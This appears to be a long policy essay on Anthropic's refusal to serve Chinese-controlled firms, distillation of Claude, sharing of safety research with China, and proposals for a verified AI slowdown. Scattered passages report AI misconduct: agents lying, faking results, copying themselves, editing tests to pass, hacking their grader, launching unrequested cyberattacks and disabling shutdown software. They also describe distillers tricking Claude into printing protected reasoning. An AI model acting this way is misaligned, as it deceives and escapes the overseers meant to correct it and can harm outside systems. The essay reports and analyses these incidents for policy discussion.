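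On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and described distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop models. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies traced DeepSeek's campaigns back to late 2024 and listed Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok among its targets. They also objected that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training costs leaves out the cost of the data it acquired through distillation. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered them.

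China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis. A spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, but said it was willing to discuss AI with the United States.

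In much of this reply, the ministry defends distillation itself, which Anthropic also considers legitimate. Anthropic objects to copying without permission through false identities and stolen cards. The reply, as Xinhua reported it, did not address the false accounts. The ministry's charge of double standards has more force, because in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors who accused it of pirating millions of books to train Claude.

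Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found Chinese organisations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. This evidence, which comes from neither Anthropic nor the American government, supports the claim that the practice is widespread. It doesn't confirm Anthropic's totals or show how much copying helps keep the gap between Chinese and American models small.

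### Whether the refusal worked

The ownership rule probably stopped open sales to Chinese subsidiaries, since Anthropic expected to lose so much revenue. It did not stop the laboratories that wanted to copy Claude, because an ownership test depends on customers giving their real names and these laboratories did not. If the September figures are right, the laboratories were collecting Claude's answers on a far larger scale in the summer of 2026 than Anthropic had reported in February.

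The rule doesn't appear to have caused the problem either, since the American agencies date the first campaigns to late 2024. But it may have pushed some ordinary Chinese customers towards the same resellers, where Anthropic can't easily tell them from distillers. The rule does give Anthropic a simpler reason to close an account, because it need only establish that a Chinese-controlled company is behind the account, not what the company does with the answers.

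Stricter checks would catch more false accounts but also turn away more honest customers. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) described this trade-off to senators in April and said the leading American companies have had mixed success in preventing misuse.

Technical defences seem to have done more to limit copying. Claude's step-by-step reasoning is especially valuable for training other models. Anthropic sends it to customers in encrypted form, and their software returns it with each new message so that Claude can continue where it left off. Distillers found that they could sometimes get Claude to print the reasoning in plain text by editing the earlier conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a countermeasure that applied first to accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026. If the conversation no longer matches the one that produced the reasoning, the request fails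 or, if the customer prefers, goes through without the reasoning.

In October, Anthropic reported that its safeguards had cut the data distillers could harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. It described these results as early, and distillers have got around its defences before. The claim has some support from the Chinese side. Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, and a person familiar with the matter partly blamed the safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same person expected further delay from a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November and restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November.

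### What the ban costs safety researchers in China

Before September 2025, the older regional ban already denied authorised access to Claude to everyone in China, including safety researchers at universities. The ownership rule extended the ban to researchers abroad who work for Chinese-controlled employers, such as those at an Alibaba laboratory in Singapore. A Chinese citizen at a British university can still use Claude.

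Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the use restrictions in its commercial terms make an exception for research. The terms allow a customer to train a competing model if Anthropic approves, but they offer no similar approval for a researcher whose country or employer is excluded. Since Anthropic wrote the rule, it could presumably make a private arrangement.

Losing access matters because outsiders mostly study a closed model by sending it prompts and analysing the answers. Without access, a team in Beijing can't repeat Anthropic's blackmail experiment on Claude, test whether a trick that defeats Qwen's safeguards also defeats Claude's, or check Anthropic's claims about a new release. The team can still read Anthropic's published research and experiment on open-weight models, whose internal workings it can inspect. These are good substitutes for many purposes, but not for studying behaviour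 that first appears in the most capable models. Anthropic may also miss flaws that Chinese researchers would have found and reported.

Some scientists get access anyway. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions", it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Safety researchers could also go through resellers, but they would be breaking Anthropic's terms and might not be able to trust their results, because they could be using a different model from the one they were promised. Moonshot's customers, for example, believed they were using Kimi. The American agencies have also advised companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, and to inform legitimate researchers. A researcher using a false account would not be informed, and might publish findings based on answers that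 a company had deliberately made worse.

Anthropic has practical reasons to be wary of an exception. It reported in February that distillers most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it tightened the checks on all these programmes. Safety experiments can also look like attacks. One Chinese laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each a different attempt to extract its reasoning, and a researcher testing how well Claude protects its reasoning might send similar requests.

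For advanced biology, Anthropic handles a similar problem by giving access to users whose identity and institution it has checked. It could do the same for safety researchers in China and cap each project's use. A cap of 50,000 exchanges would allow a substantial study, but it is a third the size of the smallest campaign in the February disclosure and about one three-thousandth of what Anthropic attributes to Alibaba between May and July. Chinese law could still require the researchers to share what they learned with the state, but that would matter less for work they intended to publish.

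## Which safety research Anthropic wants every developer to have

Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that he wanted Anthropic's safety ideas to spread everywhere, including to China, and that he would be happy if DeepSeek copied them. He had just described the company's work on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), constitutional AI (training a model to follow written principles) and ways to supervise AI systems that people can't check unaided. Chinese developers can read the safety research Anthropic publishes, though they aren't allowed to use Claude.

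Neither he nor Anthropic appears to have turned that hope into an offer. Their other main statements about sharing safety work don't name any Chinese laboratory as a recipient, and most are vague about who should benefit.

### What Anthropic shares and what it guards

The policy goes back to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which sorts the company's research into three kinds. The first is capability research, which Anthropic mostly keeps private to avoid speeding up the field. The second, "alignment capabilities", is the search for ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. The third, "alignment science", is the study of whether those methods work.

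Amodei made a similar distinction in March 2025 at a Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said Anthropic had published all its interpretability work so that others could benefit. He also said that some algorithmic secrets are worth $100 million and fit into a few lines of code. He asked for more government help against industrial espionage, which he said China was known for.

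The following month, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei urged competitors to put more money and people into interpretability research, but he named only Google DeepMind and OpenAI. He mentioned China as the target of chip controls, which he hoped would give researchers more time before powerful AI arrives.

The 2026 statements are just as general. Anthropic spoke of the whole AI development community when it handed Petri, its tool for testing models, to a nonprofit. Most recently, Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic set out to reduce the risk from everyone's models, not just its own.

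| Date | Source | Wording | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Anthropic | Safety research with "broad value for the AI community" | All, by implication |
| February 2025 | ChinaTalk | "I'd be happy to have DeepSeek copy these methods" | Names DeepSeek and China |
| March 2025 | Council on Foreign Relations | Interpretability is "a public good that benefits everyone" | All, by implication |
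| April 2025 | Amodei | "you too should invest more in interpretability" | Names only Western rivals |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Technical sharing against distillation "between peer American labs" | American only |
| 2026 | Anthropic | Tools "open and useful for the whole AI development community" | All, by implication |
| November 2026 | Amodei | Safety innovations "could be adopted by other companies" | All, by implication |

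### The race to the top

Amodei calls his theory of how good practice spreads the "race to the top". Anthropic tries to show that a responsible practice is possible, then relies on something like market pressure to make its rivals adopt it. Amodei stresses that the phrase does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

His main example is hiring. Many recruits join Anthropic because of some practice they admire, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He concedes that Anthropic has more influence when it leads the field, and that being ahead also speeds the field up.

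Amodei's best-known example of other companies following Anthropic's lead is its responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter precautions as models become more dangerous. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies all followed within months. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, objects that similar frameworks at rival laboratories don't prove Anthropic caused them, since all the companies faced the same regulatory pressure. Amodei gave this objection some support when he told ChinaTalk that the threat of legislation is often very valuable in getting other companies to behave well.

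Most of these pressures are weak in China. Amodei pointed out in the same interview that no single law binds American and Chinese companies. Hiring helps only if engineers are choosing between Anthropic and a Chinese laboratory, and few who stay in China can. Anthropic has also given up whatever influence it had through customers in China, so a Chinese bank that wants a safer model can't threaten to switch from Qwen to Claude. That leaves Anthropic's example and its published work, which still reach Chinese developers.

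### Papers, tools, joint projects and access to models

"Sharing safety research" can mean publishing a paper, releasing a tool, working on a project together or letting someone use a model. Anthropic publishes papers and releases tools for everyone, works jointly with Western partners, and refuses Chinese-controlled companies access to Claude.

Papers describe methods that readers must build and test themselves. One of the many papers listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes "inoculation prompting", in which researchers train a model on examples of cheating at programming tests but add instructions that ask for the cheating. The model then doesn't learn to cheat unasked. Any Chinese developer that trains models could try this.

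Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, saves developers much of the work of testing a model for tendencies such as deception. An "auditor" model plays out a scenario with the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the conversation. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tested models on 181 scenarios with two auditors and three judges, so each model received 181 × 2 × 3 = 1,086 sets of scores.

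Petri is open source, as is Bloom, an Anthropic tool that examines chosen behaviours in more depth. By the standard definition, an open-source licence can't exclude any person or group, so both tools are available in China. Anthropic has since passed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see the tool's results as neutral.

The licence for Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the document that sets out how Claude should think and behave, is broader still. Anyone may use the text for any purpose without asking, so Moonshot could train its next Kimi model on it.

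However, Petri, though free, may work best with paid models. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 as auditors and Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 as judges. A laboratory in Beijing would have to replace at least the Claude models, perhaps with its own, so its scores might not be comparable with Anthropic's.

Joint work requires more trust, because each side sees things the other hasn't published. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published findings from a pilot exercise testing models' alignment. Anthropic also says Britain's AI Security Institute used Petri before it was released. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced anything similar with a Chinese laboratory. Amodei told ChinaTalk that any cooperation would probably be between individual researchers.

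Anthropic's researchers generally have more access to Chinese models than Chinese researchers have to Anthropic's, because many of the best Chinese models are available to download. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that effective safety research on large models requires researchers to inspect and retrain them as well as prompt them. For that kind of work, an open Kimi model is more useful to an outsider than a closed Claude model.

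Amodei said in July that he had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). But Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign an industry letter that urged Washington to leave open-weight AI alone.

### Where safety research also helps a competitor

A practical way to classify a method is by how much it would help a developer that cared nothing about safety. A trick that halves the cost of training would help a great deal, and Anthropic keeps such tricks secret. Much of what Anthropic publishes would help such a developer somewhat, but less.

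**Interpretability.** A single neuron in a language model usually responds to a mix of unrelated concepts. Anthropic's researchers use sparse autoencoders to find combinations of neurons, called "features", that each represent one concept. They found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, though Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts. They can also strengthen or weaken a feature. When they strengthened the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

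Interpretability research has clear value for safety. In one exercise, a team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. The research also has commercial uses. Lenders may have to explain why they refused a mortgage, which they can't do if the decision came from a model nobody understands. In March 2025 Amodei said interpretability had brought Anthropic no commercial value for its first four years, but in April he said the company would try to use it to gain "a unique advantage". The findings can therefore help a rival's business, though mainly by making its models easier to trust.

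**Training methods.** In constitutional AI, a model judges answers against written principles, and developers use its judgements to train it further. This replaces much of the work of human raters. In a 2023 document, Anthropic counted the method as safety research but also cited the reduced need for human feedback as an early sign of AI speeding up AI development.

DeepSeek had already used constitutional AI when Amodei said in February 2025 that he would be happy for the company to copy it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* cites Anthropic's 2022 paper on the method and explains that DeepSeek had V3 vote on the quality of answers that no program could check. The report says this greatly improved V3's performance in subjective evaluations, and it describes feedback from language models as a route to self-improvement. DeepSeek's researchers therefore valued the method at least partly because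 it made a better product.

Constitutional AI did not make DeepSeek's models safe in the area that worried Amodei most. In the same interview, he said that a DeepSeek model had done worse than basically any other in Anthropic's tests on biological weapons, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". Constitutional AI trains a model to follow whatever principles the developer writes down, so a developer can leave out principles about weapons.

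Anthropic argued in 2023 that developers have a reason to invest in safety if safer models are also more valuable. More recently, it had Claude look for fixes for 10 alignment failures of the kind that might arise in a model's training. Claude found fixes for all 10 that didn't make the models less capable, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Competitors are most likely to adopt safety methods that help their products or at least don't harm them.

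**Misuse filters** block dangerous requests or answers. In Amodei's example, a filter has to recognise that someone who claims to be taking a virology class at Stanford may have another reason for asking how to make a particular plasmid, a small ring of DNA. Filters don't make a model more capable. But a developer can use the same software to block any subject, including the Tiananmen Square massacre, and a detailed description of a filter may help people evade it.

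Filters also do little for open-weight models, since users can remove them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, even with its safeguards in place. GLM-5.2 did seem harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models.

**Tests for biological weapons knowledge.** Anthropic checks whether a model can supply information that is hard to find through Google or in textbooks, and whether it refuses to. Anthropic's stricter precautions apply once a model lets an unskilled person do what would otherwise take something like a PhD in virology. Amodei estimated that such a model, without safeguards, would raise the number of people capable of great destruction from tens of thousands to tens of millions.

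Anthropic can safely publish that threshold, the general design of the tests and a model's scores. Publishing the questions and answers would point an attacker toward the knowledge that matters. Developers could also train on them, which would make later results meaningless. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to run the same tests would therefore need Anthropic or a government to share them privately, which takes the kind of joint work Anthropic has so far done with Western partners.

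### Whether Chinese developers should have these methods

The argument for sharing starts from the fact that an unsafe model can harm people far from where its developer built it. If each of *n* developers has an independent chance *p* of releasing a model that causes a catastrophe, then:

chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose Anthropic and nine other developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the total risk is about 9.6 per cent. If only Anthropic halves its risk, the total falls to 9.1 per cent, but if all ten halve theirs, it falls to 4.9 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company worried about catastrophe would want its competitors to use its safety methods.

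Chinese and American models seem to have similar faults. *Chinese-powered AI agents show the same deception as their US rivals* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters review of 200 documents in which agents running on Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot models lied, faked results and copied themselves during tests. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Max Tegmark, ranks Anthropic first in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) and gives failing grades to xAI from America, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe.

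Anthropic could also learn from Chinese research on reward hacking, a problem American developers have too. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026) covers a paper by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, on agents that exploit loopholes instead of solving problems as intended. For example, an agent might edit a test so that its faulty program passes.

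One argument against sharing is that it strengthens competitors, as constitutional AI seems to have strengthened V3. A laboratory whose agents are too unreliable to sell might use Anthropic's methods to make them reliable enough to sell sooner. A method that lowers the risk from each model could still raise the total risk in the formula if it led companies to release many more models, or much more powerful ones. Anthropic can reply that it has no way to withhold a paper from China alone. Keeping it from DeepSeek would also mean keeping it from universities and other Western companies, and most of the benefit of sharing would be lost.

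The other argument concerns censorship. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and officials apply it to political threats as well as technical ones. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports talks on catastrophic risks but warns that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. According to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026*, two research groups found that officials have increasingly written political requirements into technical standards for generative AI. *Red Lines*, a June 2026 report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, concludes that Chinese models are moving closer to the Communist Party's ideology with every release.

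Better alignment could help developers censor their models. Users can sometimes trick a censored model into discussing a banned subject, and a training method that makes models stick to their principles would make that harder. In theory, a developer could also use interpretability to find the model's internal feature for a banned subject and weaken it.

The objection is especially awkward for Amodei because he fears automated repression. To automate repression, an autocrat would need an AI that reliably does what its developer wants.

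Chinese developers already censor their models without Anthropic's help, so its papers probably add little to this censorship. An autocrat can also get by with a censor that works 95 per cent of the time, whereas the rest of the world needs much better odds that a very powerful Chinese system stays under human control. These are good reasons to share tests such as Petri, which reveal faults but don't give a developer much new control over its model. The case is weaker for sharing methods that let a developer decide precisely what a model will say.

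### How much Chinese developers test and publish

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic wrote that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also cited a CAISI finding that a 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

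The count of 3 in 13 covers only published testing, and some Chinese testing isn't public. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed think tank, tested 15 models from three companies in July 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT's tests have found serious risks, but that most of the reported results don't identify the model. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT extended its tests to the dangers of frontier models in February 2026. Chinese companies also have legal duties that many Western ones lack, such as reporting incidents. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) says these duties give Chinese companies stronger basic accountability on some measures.

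In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) found that practices from abroad were spreading through Chinese institutions. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments that closely follow those made by developers worldwide at a summit in Seoul. None of the Chinese companies that signed the original Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and compliance elsewhere was patchy. The article also reports that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of the Chinese commitments. A reader disputed this, writing that the second round was only a work plan that nobody had yet signed, and that DeepSeek and others had already disclosed how they were carrying out the first.

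The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab went further in July 2025, publishing a framework for managing frontier risks and an analysis of Chinese and foreign models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's tests were converging with American and British ones. The lab ran its tests with Inspect, free software from Britain's AI Security Institute that is now in Meridian Labs' collection with Petri. Inspect is the kind of safety tool Anthropic gives away, but V3 remains the clearest documented case of a Chinese developer using one of Anthropic's own methods.

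Chinese developers have taken further steps on safety since 2025, the year Anthropic's figure covers. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, to assess a version of its V4 Pro model. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) was published in November. DeepSeek couldn't revise or veto the findings, and the fee didn't depend on them. Headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, also mention a new safety department at ByteDance and a staged release of GLM-5.3.

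AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier ones but could still disable software meant to shut it down. In May, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving across the frontier models it monitors, but that safety against loss of control had stopped improving.

CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, estimate that each of the main Chinese developers has only 5 to 10 people working on alignment and reducing harm. CMLKevin and Sun have some reason to stress the shortage, because they are seeking support for a project to supply more help, but they also teach courses that laboratory employees attend. Employees told them that managers want senior researchers to work on capabilities and consider delays too costly. A team of that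 size could run Petri on each new model, but it would struggle to adapt many of Anthropic's training methods as well.

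## From safety talks to a coordinated slowdown with China

A Chinese laboratory can use Anthropic's published safety methods without permission. A joint slowdown is harder because each country would have to slow its own AI development and would want proof that the other was doing the same. In early 2025, Amodei doubted that talks with China would achieve much. By September 2026, he wanted the US government to seek a coordinated slowdown with China, on strict conditions.

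People use the word "cooperation" for arrangements that demand very different things of a government:

- *Dialogue* is talk between experts or officials. Neither side promises anything, so neither has anything to check.
- *Incident reporting* means telling the other side when something goes wrong, for instance when an AI agent escapes from a test and attacks outside computers. A government has to admit failures it might prefer to hide.
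- *Common standards* are rules that both countries apply at home, such as testing every new model for help with biological weapons.
- *Verified limits* cap what developers may build, or how fast, and let each country check that the other is respecting the cap.

### 2025: low expectations

In February 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that he was "relatively skeptical" of cooperation with China but that "we should try". No higher authority can enforce an agreement between the two countries, and he expected them to race by default. He understood that American officials had tried to discuss AI safety with China and found little interest.

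Three months earlier, however, Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a shared standard, though neither side can check whether the other follows it. Amodei could imagine more treaties or shared goals of this kind making AI perhaps 10 per cent safer, and he wanted to "seize that 10%". When his interviewer, Jordan Schneider, suggested China's climate policy as a hopeful precedent, Amodei answered that China had kept some of its climate commitments but not others, and that he expected a similar record on AI.

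Anything more ambitious would depend on stronger evidence of danger. Amodei said a "truly convincing demonstration" that AI was an imminent danger to civilisation might change both governments' calculations. The existing arguments worried him, but he thought they were nowhere near strong enough to persuade two competing superpowers to pause. He told people who wanted a pause that producing such evidence should be their "number one task".

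That month governments and companies met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, which Anthropic called a "missed opportunity" in a statement afterwards. The company wanted democracies to lead in AI, and it wanted international talks to deal more fully with security risks from people misusing AI and from AI acting on its own. It also wanted governments to make developers in their own countries be open about their safety plans. The statement did not mention China, which could have joined such talks and adopted such rules without giving up any AI development. China signed the summit's declaration, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

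At the Council on Foreign Relations in March, Amodei called interpretability research a public good. He was offering it to other developers, and the offer required nothing from the Chinese government.

### January 2026: nobody to enforce a halt

By January 2026, Amodei mainly doubted that a slowdown could be enforced. At Davos and in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he saw no good way to hold authoritarian countries to one. In the essay, he made an exception for biological weapons. He thought even dictatorships might accept restraint there because they don't want mass bioterrorism either.

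For the United States, he proposed starting with laws that make AI companies disclose their safety practices, and adding binding rules once there was more evidence of danger. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objected that this was too slow by his own forecast. He expected powerful AI within a year or two, but California took almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass a fairly light disclosure law. The objection is stronger for a treaty, because two governments have to agree to it.

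In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei wrote that disclosure laws and chip controls were "not enough" but had "felt like all that was possible". He thought the evidence had since become undeniable, and his main example was the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview.

### June and July 2026: the option to slow down

On 4 June, Anthropic's institute for studying the effects of AI published *When AI builds itself*, a report on "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system designs a better successor, which designs a better one still. Anthropic did not say it had reached that point, but it described rapid progress towards it. According to *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026), Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code a day as two years earlier, and AI models were writing 80 per cent of the company's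 code. The length of task that models could reliably complete alone was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold in a year, for example from one day's work to eight.

Anthropic feared that small faults could compound as models built their successors. It concluded that slowing development to gain time would "likely be a good thing" if the world could do it effectively. That would require several well-funded laboratories near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and to be able to verify that the others had stopped.

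This describes verified limits, which Anthropic presented as an option the world should have, not as a plan for that summer. Goldstein points out that the word "China" never appears in its discussion of how to manage the process. In practice the conditions include China, because the labs closest behind the American ones are Chinese.

For comparison, Anthropic mentions the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. For 13 years, each country kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. That worked because missiles are large and have only one purpose. Anthropic writes that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", that the chips and electricity they need have many other uses, and that anyone who cheats could take the lead. It also warns that arms control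 took decades to build and that AI developers have less time than that.

The figures on Claude's training can be used to estimate what anyone cheating on a slowdown would have to hide. The 32,000 H100 chips that could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days would need 48 to 64 megawatts, including cooling. A large aluminium smelter uses several times as much. Inspectors who looked only for heavy electricity use would have to sort through many Chinese factories, so they would probably also need records of where the chips went or access to the laboratories.

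In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition that addressed this practical difficulty. It asked the American government to support work with other countries on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over AI research. Amodei and his fellow co-founders Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By mid-September, nearly 1,400 people had signed, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026).

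The signatories wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow down together. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Their request was modest and a sensible first step. Singer says the science of verification is in its early stages and nobody yet knows what is technically possible. The request also required little of China, whose engineers could work on ways to check data centres without their government agreeing to any checks.

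### September 2026: a plan in three steps

Amodei went further on 12 September, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Four days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Mok (2026) recounts in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all publicly supported the essay's direction within nine hours of its publication.

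Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The agents had also tried to hack the program grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

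He also wrote that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could barely act in the world or deceive anyone, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared trying to fix AI's alignment then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believed that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the danger. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make each model safe and having outsiders confirm it, not halting training.

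This was roughly the kind of evidence he had asked for in 2025, and it persuaded his main American competitors but, at first, neither government. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) reports that President Trump replied that whoever wins AI wins. China's foreign ministry called the essay fear-mongering. Singer thinks Beijing's position may change if Chinese companies begin to see similar dangers in their own models.

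**Embedded evaluators.** In the plan's first step, each company would give a team from an outside organisation, such as the nonprofit METR, the same kind of continuing access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else, and in October announced that it had given six METR staff such access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

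**Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need government support, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. They would also have to decide what to limit. Leicht's options include model abilities, the use of computing power, and the division of resources between running current models and developing new ones. According to 龙's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, a Chinese account of Amodei's CBS interview on 13 September, Amodei suggested that the evaluators could help set a maximum speed by telling companies what pace evaluation can keep up with.

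**Global coordination.** Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In his summary of the plan, Amodei qualifies this with "to the extent this is possible" and insists on taking the difficulty of verification seriously. He expects some steps to be much harder than others, but they don't have to happen strictly in order, so talks with Beijing could begin before American companies agreed on their own limits.

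### The third step in detail

According to a reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), the essay's message on China is that working with it gives the United States and its allies time to make AI safe. But Amodei also says what democracies should do while China has not agreed to slow down.

Amodei wants any slowdown among American companies to be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slowed by more than that, he argues, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would "pull ahead" (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). As quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger" to the United States and the world. He argues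 that the Chinese projects might lose control of their AI and, even if they didn't, China could use it to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

In that passage Amodei credits American companies with "carefully preventing" the risks that Chinese projects would run. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, where he describes the OpenAI incident and says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. His argument about military power is stronger, because that danger would remain even if developers in both countries were equally careful.

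To protect the lead, he recommends that the United States:

- sell China neither powerful AI chips nor the equipment for making them;
- crack down on chip smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres outside China, as Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports;
- act against unauthorised distillation by companies in authoritarian countries;
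- strengthen security at American AI companies.

China's cooperation would therefore not be a condition for American companies to begin slowing down. It would determine how long they could continue. A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *r* be the speed of progress in democracies and *c* the speed in China, each as a fraction of normal speed. If democracies slow down more than China does, the time they gain before China draws level is:

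extra time = lead × (1 − r) ÷ (c − r)

Suppose the lead is four months and democracies go at half speed. If China doesn't slow down, *c* is 1 and the extra time is four months. It would still be four months if the democracies slowed down less, because with *c* at 1 the extra time always equals the lead. If China goes at three-quarters speed, the extra time doubles to eight months. For the extra time to reach the one or two years that Amodei wants, China would have to slow to 67 or 58 per cent of its normal speed, respectively. If China slowed as much as the democracies did, there would be no limit to the extra time.

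Democracies could gain the same amount of time without China's help if they had the lead of one to two years that Anthropic hopes for by 2028. Chip controls and an agreement with Beijing are therefore two ways to get time for safety work. This calculation assumes that Chinese developers would progress at the same speed whatever American ones did. If they rely heavily on American models and methods, as American agencies claim, an American slowdown would also slow them somewhat.

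The rule also requires someone to measure the lead. Bauschard asks which abilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long, since one country might have the best model and the other the most robots in its factories. Estimates of the gap between open and closed models range from about two months to ten, depending on the test. A government would allow almost no slowdown if it used the lowest estimate, but might fall behind without noticing if it used the highest.

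Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to pace development. Using them in China would mean giving outsiders the access of an employee at DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Beijing would presumably want equivalent access to Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither side would accept this easily, since Chinese officials would suspect the evaluators of spying and Anthropic does not even let Chinese-controlled companies use Claude. Evaluators from a neutral country, or checks on chips and electricity that reveal little about a model, might be more acceptable, but they would also show less about whether a company was keeping its promise.

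In the CBS interview, Amodei said the United States and China could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons, because "even the Chinese don't want that". Shultz took offence at the word "even" and considered the concession minimal. Still, the proposal has an advantage as a common standard, because neither government would have to give up anything it wants.

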